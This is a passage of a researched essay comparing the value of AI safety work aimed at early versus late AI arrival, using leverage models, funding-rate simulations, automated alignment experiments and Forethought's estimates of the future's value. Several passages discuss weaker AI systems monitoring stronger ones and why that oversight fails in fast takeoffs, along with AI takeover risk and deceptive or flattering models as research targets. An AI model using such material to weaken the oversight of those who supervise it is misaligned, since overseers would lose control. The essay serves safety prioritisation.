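Cotton-Barratt's first model leaves out this later work. His second goes to the other extreme and assumes that all future work results from work already done.

Suppose people have done h units of work on a problem so far, and the total will have grown by a factor of G when the deadline comes. The final total is then hG. One extra unit today makes it (h + 1)G. With logarithmic returns, the gain in the chance of success is proportional to

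ln[(h + 1)G] − ln[hG] = ln(1 + 1/h) ≈ 1/h.

G cancels, and the date of the deadline no longer matters. If the extra unit adds 1% to the work done so far, the final total will also be 1% higher, whether the deadline is three years away or thirty. The ratio of values becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

where h(S) is the past work on the problem of early AI and h(L) is the past work on the problem of late AI. Five of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated the ratio h(L)/h(S) at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. With the median of 3 and the earlier median of 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities,

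0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

In this model, work aimed at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI, whereas in the first model it was less than a third as valuable. The colleagues' estimates differ enough to reverse this answer too. With an estimate of 6.5, work aimed at early AI is 1.4 times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, and with an estimate of 10 it is 2.2 times as valuable.

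The estimates of h are as dated as the others. A ratio of 3 means that by 2015 people had done three times as much work on the late problem as on the early one. The ratio may have reversed since then, because much recent research is on language models, which early AI would probably resemble. Suppose the field has now done twice as much work on the early problem. For someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, the value of early work relative to late work is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so late work is eight times as valuable.

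Cotton-Barratt writes that the two models "deliberately try to err in different directions", and he expects the truth to lie between them. He thinks the second model's assumptions are probably unrealistic, because attention to AI safety doesn't come only from earlier attention, and a field can stop growing long before its deadline. Both errors favour late AI. The model also treats the two problems as separate, although someone recruited to work on one could move to the other, and he isn't sure whether that error favours early or late AI.

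He still concluded that early and late work are probably of similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project in one scenario can be worth more than a typical project in the other. He also concluded that work on the late problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people should design it with that in mind.

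A small extension covers the ground between the models. Let φ be the share of the field's growth that existing work causes, with outside events causing the rest. If the total grows at a rate g, an extra unit done today grows by a factor of (1 + g)^(φT) over T years, while the total grows by (1 + g)^T. If past work is equally relevant to both scenarios, the leverage multiplier for a gap of T years is

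(1 + g)^((1 − φ)T).

| Share of growth caused by existing work (φ) | 10-year gap, 15% growth | 10-year gap, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in the first model) | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 100% (as in the second model) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A 20% chance of early arrival requires a multiplier of 4. At 25% growth, the multiplier stays above 4 as long as existing work causes less than about 38% of the growth. At 15% growth, it reaches 4 only if existing work causes almost none of the growth.

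Nobody has measured φ for AI safety. A commenter on Ord's essay thought it was low, and that the field grew with time or AI progress rather than in response to earlier safety work. The long history of most of the big donors suggests otherwise. φ also differs between projects, since a mentoring scheme may lead to years of work by other people and a technical paper that nobody follows up leads to none.

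### Saving money to spend later

Donors can also fund more work later by investing their money now. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled this choice for the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend and save.

The funder can spend money on research or on influence over the companies that develop AI. Both have steeply diminishing returns within a year. Doubling the year's research budget yields only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget yields 15% more influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated, and influence loses half its value in under three years, for instance because other companies take the lead. The funder starts with $4 billion, and unspent money grows at 20% a year at first and at about 8.5% in the long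 run.

Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The program searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that could make the work irrelevant.

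Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated actual spending at 3% at most. The best average rate up to 2030 depended on AI's median arrival date and on how hard the problem was. They called the problem "easy" if the chance of success would have been 25% had AI arrived immediately, "medium" if 10%, and "hard" if 4%.

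| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster with a median timeline of 2030 but more slowly with a later one, because a later median leaves time to save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

The gains are smaller than one might expect from the differences in spending. The best plan was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. It was 15% to 50% better than a projection of the community's actual spending, although another version of the write-up gives 5% to 35%. These gains are proportional, so a plan that is 15% better would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

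Cook and Corlouer also used the model to look for cases in which a funder should plan for a date other than the one she expects. They found that a funder who expects late AI should spend as if it were coming early when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays fast or is about to become much more expensive. Cases in which a funder who expects early AI should save for a late arrival were rarer. They required a low chance of success now, a steep improvement within reach over the next few decades, and a low risk of other disasters.

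The main objection is to the assumption of a single funder. A reviewer thought the approach sound for anyone who controls the entire budget. But a donor who controls only part of it has to predict how the others will react, so the problem becomes a game and may have a different solution. The reviewer also found mistakes serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. In one place, the value of spending after a warning that AI was imminent seemed to depend on the units the user chose for money. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after such a warning and that he hoped to publish corrections.

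Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for. This matters most if AI arrives late, because outsiders may then do most of the work. Their inputs are also out of date. More than half of the $32 billion from which they derived the funder's starting capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, a funder with less capital spends a smaller share of it each year, while shorter timelines raise that share.

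Later calculations with the same model gave less extreme rates. When Cook replaced his single best guesses with ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best simple plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. In a follow-up, he estimated how much a funder gains by changing her plan when her timelines change. The gain was about 40% if she went from near certainty in a median of 2039 to near certainty in a median of 2027, and about 20% if she went the other way. She gained little by changing her plan if her confidence in the earlier date only rose from 40% to 60%.

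*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate model in which donors choose a spending rate once a decade for two centuries, and money left over after AI arrives has some value. In this model too, donors should spend faster when timelines are shorter.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Money saved until AI can do safety research could buy far more of it than money spent now. Recruiting and training people takes years, while Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for. This is one reason it suggests that funders focus on somewhat later arrival dates than researchers do.

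AI labour counts towards field size, so an equal amount A in both scenarios lowers the leverage multiplier to

(R(L) + A) ÷ (R(S) + A).

Suppose humans do 1 unit of research before an early deadline and 10 before a late one.

| AI labour in both scenarios (A) | Leverage multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

For someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, field size alone no longer justifies favouring that scenario once AI systems do more than twice as much research as humans would do before the early deadline.

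Experiments in 2026 showed that AI systems can already do some of this research cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one, as humans may one day have to train systems smarter than themselves. The training is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then closed 97% in five more days, for about $22 per hour of AI work.

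The result didn't carry over everywhere. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on programming, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested teams of five AI agents on ten problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents trained small models to behave better on public tests. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced human researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, compared with $150 for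 a human. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours allowed would cost $960, excluding the cost of training the models, and one human idea could cost up to $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The more important result for the value of human work is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups of agents had read the same published research, so earlier human work may still have helped them. But once agents are working on a well-understood fault, one more human idea for fixing it seems to add little.

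Much alignment research cannot be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of tests implies about a more powerful model. It argues that training AI agents to produce research that humans approve of will leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents trained in the same way will also tend to make the same mistakes, so many studies may contain little independent evidence.

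If n studies estimate the same quantity equally well and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent studies. With a correlation of 0.05, the average of a thousand studies is about as accurate as that of 20 independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people who overlook such correlations could become confident in a dangerous system and deploy it, in which case the additional research would have done harm.

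A should therefore measure useful research, and its value will differ between kinds of work. It might be 20 for problems with clear scores, which gives a multiplier of 1.4, and 1 for problems that need difficult judgement, which gives a multiplier of 5.5. The field-size argument for early work is much stronger in the second case.

### When AI labour differs between scenarios

A can differ between the two scenarios. If AI systems do A(S) research before an early deadline and A(L) before a late one, the multiplier is (R(L) + A(L)) ÷ (R(S) + A(S)). Once AI systems do nearly all the research, the multiplier is close to A(L)/A(S), and the amount of human research hardly affects it.

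The length of the takeoff is one reason for a difference. Forethought expects slower takeoffs if AI arrives later. AI will probably automate the fastest ways of improving itself first, and if each improvement is hard to find, powerful AI will take longer to arrive and the takeoff after it will be slower. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. In the model, the company's computing power doubles every six months, and 5% of it goes to safety research.

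Suppose the early takeoff lasts nine months and the late one 18, both start with the same computing power, and A(S) is 20. If safety research is proportional to the amount of computing power it uses, the longer takeoff yields 3.8 times as much research. A(L) is then about 77, and the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 4.1. Gan instead assumes that learning about safety depends on the *share* of computing power, so doubling the length of the takeoff only doubles the research, and the multiplier is 2.4. Someone who needs a multiplier of 4 therefore gets it only under the first assumption.

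The share of AI research that goes to safety may itself change. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Within research driven by AI systems, safety's share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share for safety research. If a law requiring one took years to pass, it would raise A(L) and leave A(S) unchanged.

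Gan's results suggest that the share could matter a great deal. In a scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the risk to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The same policy cuts a starting risk of 25% to 14%. These figures depend on Gan's input judgements about risk, so they are not forecasts.

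How much AI labour counts also depends on which milestone is the deadline. The safety research that AI systems do during the 18 months of Gan's takeoff belongs in A if the deadline is AI that beats top experts, but not if the deadline is the Automated Coder.

Present work can also make the AI labour more productive. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and humans refine the results. Anthropic likewise thinks that checking results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck. Suppose better tests make the AI labour 1% more productive. If A is 20 in both scenarios, the tests add 0.2 units of research. To add as much directly, humans would have to do a fifth more research before the early deadline than they otherwise would.

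Unlike recruiting, this kind of multiplication can increase research within a few years. The extra 0.2 units increase total research by 0.95% in the early scenario and 0.67% in the late one, again a multiplier of 1.4. This calculation assumes that nobody else would have built the tests. Other people have more time to build them if AI arrives late, and if they would have done so before takeoff began, her tests add nothing in that scenario.

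## Tractability in early and late scenarios

Each researcher in a small field makes up a larger share of the total, but may still achieve nothing. If ten people have one day to build a bridge, an eleventh increases the workforce by 10%, but they still won't finish it. The 1/R rule ignores this possibility. Under logarithmic returns, 10% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success in a small field as in a large one. The size of that addition is the problem's *tractability*, which could differ greatly between early and late scenarios.

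### Foresight

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord guessed that nearsightedness could make early research worth less than a tenth as much as later research. His guess accounts for misdirected research, work that later tools would have made much easier, and work that other people would have done anyway. The 1/R rule already accounts for the last of these, so applying Ord's full discount on top of it counts part of the loss twice.

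Cotton-Barratt's first model has a separate input for foresight, the relevance ratio n(S)/n(L). His five colleagues put it at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Their estimates of the ratio of field sizes varied far more, from 1.4 to 30. If the other inputs stay at their medians, early work is more valuable than late work across the whole range of foresight estimates, from 1.1 times as valuable at the lowest to 6.6 times at the highest.

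If relevance fades at a constant rate, a ratio of 1.5 over the 35 years between his two scenarios becomes 1.1 over ten years. Ord's factor of ten, spread over the roughly thirty years he had in mind, becomes 2.2 over ten years, even with the double counting. Foresight therefore provides only a small part of a required advantage of 4 when the deadlines are ten years apart.

The rate may not be constant, because a change of technology or of leading company can make a lot of research obsolete at once. Forethought compares three dates for fully automated AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. By 2035 China may have taken the lead, and by 2045 it is about as likely to lead as the United States. A study of how one company supervises its models is therefore much more likely to be useful if automation comes in 2027 than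 if it comes in 2045. Money, political influence and committed supporters keep their value better, as Ord noted, because people can direct them at whatever problem turns out to matter.

Greenblatt favours work on short timelines partly because of this ease of targeting and partly because short timelines are riskier, and he thinks riskier scenarios offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He also expects people to reason better when planning for something close, because they think about it more concretely. Ord accepts part of this case. In his interview with Wiblin, he agrees that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready.

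The psychological benefit has a drawback, since a problem that is easy to think about will also attract more people. Cotton-Barratt considered this in 2015 but suspected that a bias against working on unlikely early scenarios was stronger. Someone who rightly gives early AI a 1% chance will, in most cases where it doesn't arrive early, conclude in hindsight that the chance was effectively zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards. That deterrent must be weaker now that "early" often means within five years and many forecasters give it a substantial probability.

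### Work that takes years

Even when we know what would help in an early scenario, there may not be time to do it. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may need a decade to reach a position that matters for AI. Outreach to school pupils and building an AI safety community in China are also much less valuable if fully automated AI research arrives in 2027. Such projects have almost no leverage in an early scenario, however few people work on them.

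Many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will be more skilled and more senior if AI comes late. This gives beginners a reason to favour work aimed at late scenarios, and experienced researchers a reason to favour early ones.

If a field's total work grows 25% a year and two deadlines are ten years apart, field size gives a multiplier of 9.3. Suppose that, because of inexperience, an average year of work achieves half as much before the early deadline as before the late one. The effective difference in field size then doubles, and the multiplier is about 19 for a veteran whose own output stays the same. A student who achieves a fifth as much per year before the early deadline as before the late one has a multiplier of 3.7. If both give early arrival a 20% chance, they need a multiplier of 4 to favour early AI, so the veteran should aim at early AI and the student, just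 barely, at late AI.

### Influence over the people who build AI

A safety method is useful only if the developers of powerful AI adopt it. Forethought notes that many people in AI safety work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so these companies are fairly likely to adopt new methods today. Their leaders may also listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Forethought expects this influence to fade. Governments become more likely to take control as the years pass, and safety researchers would probably find officials harder to reach than company leaders, even with the extra time to make political contacts. Researchers would have even less influence if China took the lead.

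Kokotajlo made a similar argument about his own influence in an online discussion in 2020. He thought AI was more likely to come from Asia if it arrived late, while most of the people who could pass his ideas to AI developers were in the United States. Another participant objected that one person's influence has little to do with his country's share of AI development, just as a country's GDP is a poor guide to one citizen's income. The participant also expected new ideas to matter more than resources, which would help small, inventive groups. Kokotajlo replied that building AI would increasingly resemble building a bigger airport or dam.

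The effect could be large. Cook and Corlouer's spending model assumes that influence over AI companies loses half its value in under three years. At that rate, influence gained today will be worth more than ten times as much in three years as in thirteen. But the assumption applies only to influence over companies. Ord told Wiblin that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that national or international projects may displace companies at the frontier. Someone whose plan depends on legislation could therefore have more influence if AI comes late.

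### Whether late arrival makes takeoff faster or slower

Many proposed safeguards use a trusted, weaker AI system to supervise a stronger one. The weaker system can monitor the stronger one's behaviour, help to train it, and protect important computers from attack. Forethought argues that these safeguards work less well in a fast takeoff, because the stronger system soon becomes far more capable than its supervisor and people have less time to react. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord also warns that if AI makes five years of progress in one year, society may skip the smaller accidents, known as *warning shots*, that would otherwise have prompted regulation.

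Kokotajlo and Forethought disagree about whether takeoff would be faster if AI came early or late. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected a late takeoff to be faster, because there would be more *hardware overhang* (computing power already in place that a new method could use immediately). He also thought a late breakthrough was more likely to come from a sudden insight. He considered warning shots the best hope of a good outcome, so he counted the slower takeoff in early scenarios as a reason to focus on short timelines. Forethought expects late takeoffs to be slower, partly because if improvements are hard to find, AI will both arrive later and take off more slowly.

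Both arguments can be right, because they assume different causes of delay. If AI is late because every step is difficult, the later steps will probably be slow too. If it is late because research stalls until someone finds a new method, that method may have ten years of accumulated chips to run on. A moratorium could produce the second kind of delay. Ord favours one, but in the interview with Wiblin he accepts that it might let computing power build up and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. A forecast of takeoff speed in the late scenario therefore has to account for why AI would be late.

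Even if early takeoffs are faster, early AI could be safer in another respect, because it is more likely to use today's methods. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. Forethought contrasts them with a hypothetical system trained from scratch to win strategy games, which would be much harder to teach. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is probably lower if AI comes late, and concludes that safety work would then have less risk to remove. If the late scenario has a 10% risk of catastrophe, extra work can reduce it by at most ten percentage points.

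A high risk in the early scenario could mean that there is a lot left to fix, or that nobody can fix the problem in time. Telling which requires a rule for how the chance of success depends on the amount of work and the problem's difficulty.

### Modelling difficulty with odds

The logarithmic rule treats every order of magnitude of difficulty as equally likely, but a hump is probably more realistic. Let P be the chance of success, and let the *odds* of success be P ÷ (1 − P), so that a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. One convenient hump gives

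P ÷ (1 − P) = (R/m)^b,

where R is the total work done before the deadline and m is the amount that would give a 50% chance. The exponent b sets how strongly the odds respond to work. Doubling the work doubles the odds if b is 1 and quadruples them if b is 2. The marginal impact of work is the slope of P:

marginal impact = b × P(1 − P) ÷ R.

Field size still matters because the formula divides by R. The new factor, P(1 − P), is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so extra work does little when the field will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail. The factor is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

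Suppose that b is 1, that the problem is equally hard in both scenarios, and that the field does ten times as much work before the late deadline. If the odds of success are o in the early scenario, they are 10o in the late one. Dividing one marginal impact by the other gives

leverage multiplier = ((1 + 10o) ÷ (1 + o))².

This equals (1 + 9P)², where P is the chance of success in the early scenario. The next table also applies the 2015 medians for probability (0.22) and foresight (1.5), assuming success is worth the same in both scenarios.

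| Early odds (o) | Chance of success, early | Chance of success, late | Leverage multiplier from work and difficulty | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.32 | 24% | 76% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 30 | 10 |

Logarithmic returns would give a multiplier of 10 in every row. The odds model gives 10 only when success in the early scenario is exactly as likely as failure in the late one, so that P(1 − P) is the same in both. The advantage of early work grows when prospects are better than that, because the late field will probably succeed without help, and shrinks when they are worse. At odds of 0.01, the tenfold advantage from field size is almost gone.

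Using the 2015 medians, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the multiplier is 1 ÷ (0.22 × 1.5), or about 3.0. Solving (1 + 9P)² = 3.0 gives a P of about 8%. If P is lower, work aimed at early AI is worth less than work aimed at late AI, even though the early field is a tenth the size of the late one.

The threshold depends on how likely early arrival is. Leaving foresight out, a researcher who gives early arrival a 20% chance needs a multiplier of 4, so she must put the early field's chance of success at 11% or more. At a 10% chance of early arrival, she needs a multiplier of 9 and a chance of success of at least 22%. She can therefore accept the whole argument from neglectedness and still prefer late scenarios because she is pessimistic about success in early ones.

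### Does greater risk mean more leverage?

The scenarios may differ in more than the amount of work. A fast takeoff, for instance, could make the early problem harder. Someone who can estimate the chance of success in each scenario directly doesn't need a separate model of the takeoff. As long as b is the same in both,

leverage multiplier = R(L)/R(S) × P(S)(1 − P(S)) ÷ [P(L)(1 − P(L))],

where P(S) and P(L) now stand for the chances of success in the early and late scenarios. (Lower-case p remains the probability that each scenario occurs.) The part after R(L)/R(S) isolates the effect of risk.

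| Chance of success, early | Chance of success, late | Effect of risk on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | × 2.8 |
| 20% | 80% | × 1 |
| 10% | 50% | × 0.36 |
| 1% | 10% | × 0.11 |

Early AI is riskier in every row, but the extra risk increases leverage only in the first row. Greenblatt's argument from risk therefore holds if late AI will probably go well and early AI has a roughly even chance of going well. If the field instead has a 10% chance of success in the early scenario and an even chance in the late one, the same argument counts against short-timeline work. Greenblatt notes that his claim depends on his views about risk and about which interventions have the most leverage.

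Greenblatt's published estimates fall in the range where the claim holds. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with progressively less support for safety work, and puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. The situations differ in how seriously institutions treat the risk, not in when AI arrives, but they show how much the risk term, P(1 − P), can contribute. It is 0.065 at a 7% risk and 0.19 at a 75% risk, so Plan E has 2.9 times the leverage of Plan A if the safety field is the same size in both. With equal fields, leverage can be at most 3.8 times Plan A's at any level of risk, and it falls below Plan A's when the risk exceeds 93%.

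Greenblatt nevertheless recommends concentrating on Plans C and D rather than Plan E, the most dangerous case. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has some computing power to use for reducing the risk. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will. The odds formula reflects this difference only if b is lower in Plan E, where there may be nobody to put a good method into practice.

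The formula also implies that a fast takeoff can raise or lower leverage, depending on the chance of success without it. Suppose a fast takeoff divides the odds of success by five, however much work is done. If the chance of success would otherwise have been 90%, it falls to 64%, and extra work becomes 2.6 times as effective. If it would have been 20%, it falls to about 5%, and extra work becomes less than a third as effective. Extra work becomes more effective when the chance would otherwise have been above about 69%, and less effective when it would have been below that. So even if Forethought is right that early takeoffs are faster, optimists should conclude that this raises leverage, and pessimists that it lowers it.

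### When the early scenario looks nearly hopeless

In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that the chance of success was 1% without warning shots and 10% with them. He thought he would probably do more good by focusing on scenarios with warning shots. The other participant had objected that he couldn't control whether warning shots happened. Kokotajlo compared their absence to a black hole heading for Earth. Nobody can rule out such a black hole, but it makes sense to plan as if there isn't one, because almost nothing would help if there were.

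With his own numbers, the odds model supports his view. For equal fields, work does about nine times as much good at a 10% chance of success as at a 1% chance, so he should focus on warning-shot scenarios unless their probability is below about 10%.

The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to short timelines. The field is smaller in the early scenario, but it may also be in serious trouble in the late one. Whether the reasoning applies depends on b. The next table shows the leverage multiplier for different values of b, still assuming a tenfold difference in total work and equal difficulty in both scenarios.

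| Chance of success, early | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 50% | 14 | 30 | 255 |

When the odds are very low, the multiplier is close to 10^(1 − b). If b is 2, the multiplier falls towards 0.1, so a unit of work does only a tenth as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. Research has increasing returns at such low odds because each contribution makes later ones more effective until success becomes likely, so a bigger field makes each researcher more useful. If b is 1, the small field's advantage and its poor prospects cancel, and extra work does almost the same amount of good in both scenarios. If b is 0.5, the early scenario's multiplier stays at 3.2 or more however low the odds, which is just enough to favour early work on the 2015 medians.

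The exponent b also measures how precisely someone thinks she knows the problem's difficulty. If b is 2, she is 50% confident that the difficulty lies within a particular threefold range. The range is ninefold if b is 1 and 81-fold if b is 0.5. The test in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* allows no tenfold range more than a 30% probability, which requires b to be about 0.54 or less. Dismissing the early scenario as hopeless therefore requires both pessimism and a fairly precise belief about how much work the problem needs.

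Someone who holds such a belief should still consider what follows if it is wrong. Suppose she is 90% confident in a model with b equal to 1 in which the early field has a 0.1% chance of success. She gives the other 10% to a more hopeful model with the same exponent, in which the chance is 30%. In both models, the odds of success are ten times higher in the late scenario. If she were certain of the first model, her leverage multiplier would be 1.0. Averaging the marginal impact over both models before dividing the early figure by the late one gives 9.1. The hopeful model accounts for about 96% of the value of her early work.

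## What success is worth in each scenario

The comparisons so far have given a percentage-point cut in the risk of disaster the same value whether AI arrives early or late. But if disaster is avoided, the world after the transition could be much better in one case than in the other. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill tried to estimate the difference in their January 2026 note for Forethought.

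### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill describe the future with two numbers. P is the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by AI. K is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where 0 is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then P × K.

*Takeover impact* comes from raising P, for instance through alignment research. *Trajectory impact* comes from raising K, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI. If some work raises P to P′ and K to K′, it adds

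(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.27. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.0027. Raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008, about three times as much, although it may be harder.

How much each kind of work achieves therefore depends on how well the other problem is going. Preventing a takeover achieves little if the survivors will waste the future, and so does improving the future if AI will take over anyway. The calculation has to multiply a reduction in takeover risk by K, and an improvement in K by P. K and P may both depend on when AI arrives.

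### Three dates and four probabilities

Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does today, with little use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements on AI. Software improvements drive very fast progress, so one government or company may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. By 2035, society has had a decade to get used to AI of roughly today's level, perhaps with a slump in the industry during that time. By 2045, AI has long been part of the economy, and people have had twenty more years to think about the transition.

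To estimate K for each date, the authors assume that nearly all the expected value lies in *near-best* futures. K is then the probability of reaching one, provided that AI doesn't take over. They think four things must go right:

- Power does not become extremely concentrated, meaning that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, ends civilisation or does it lasting damage.
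- Enough people have good enough values, meaning values that would lead them to near-best ones after careful reflection.
- Reflection and bargaining succeed. People don't fix their values too early or fall for ideas that corrupt them, and groups with different values manage to make deals that benefit both.

A near-best future might still not follow. The authors have no strong view on how the chance that it does varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. Any constant would cancel when they compare two dates.

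Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above has gone right. The products in the last row are recalculated from the other rows.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
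| Successful reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Both authors think 2035 is the best of the three dates. Compared with 2027, institutions have more warning of each problem, and science and philosophy have had eight more years to produce solutions. Compared with 2045, the world spends fewer years in the period when AI can help people build weapons but superintelligence has not yet provided defences. However, catastrophes caused by such weapons make little difference to the totals.

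MacAskill's estimates of K are about a quarter of Taylor's or less, mainly because he is more pessimistic about the values people would end up with. He gives some weight to the idea that only people who are already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (roughly, impartial concern for everyone's welfare) would end up with near-best values. His pessimism hardly affects the choice between dates, because it lowers K at all three.

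Taylor and MacAskill differ more on reflection. Taylor's estimate falls from 55% in 2035 to 40% in 2045, because she worries that AI will spread persuasive ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse. MacAskill's estimate barely falls. He thinks the best ideas would usually win in an open society, but that a state that controls information might better survive such a contest, an argument he credits to Taylor. Taylor also points out that this row assumes success in the earlier ones. Those problems were probably harder to solve in a fast takeoff, so solving them in 2027 is stronger evidence of a society's competence than solving them later.

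### Concentrated power and Chinese leadership

Taylor's first row combines two dangers. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and gives extreme concentration of power about a 50% chance if it does. For the United States the chances of a decisive advantage are 85%, 55% and 35%. The risk that a coup then puts a tiny group in charge is 22%, 10% and 7%, because a slower takeoff leaves more time to prevent one. The risk of extreme concentration is therefore

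- 2027: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24%
- 2035: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 21%
- 2045: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07 = 27%, which she lowers to 25%.

The total risk is similar in 2027 and 2045, but an American coup accounts for almost four-fifths of it in 2027, while Chinese leadership accounts for about nine-tenths of it in 2045.

MacAskill reasons in a similar way. He puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60%, and the chance that the United States beats China in the race at 95%, 80% and 50%. He gives extreme concentration a 50% chance under Chinese leadership and a 10% to 20% chance under American leadership, depending on the year. For 2035, the middle figures and a 10% chance under American leadership give a risk of 0.75 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 13.5%, which leaves the 86.5% in the table.

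A hundred people could share control of the world and still pass the 20-person limit, so the effects of milder concentration appear under values instead. Both authors think that a smaller ruling group is less likely to include people with good enough values, and that a small group is more likely to rule if China leads. Chinese leadership therefore lowers K in more than one row.

### The threshold for work against takeover

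Forethought's figures include two estimates of how much more valuable the future would be after a success in 2035 than after one in 2027. Taylor's estimates make it 1.29 times as valuable, and MacAskill's make it 1.54 times as valuable. A team would therefore have to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 or 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

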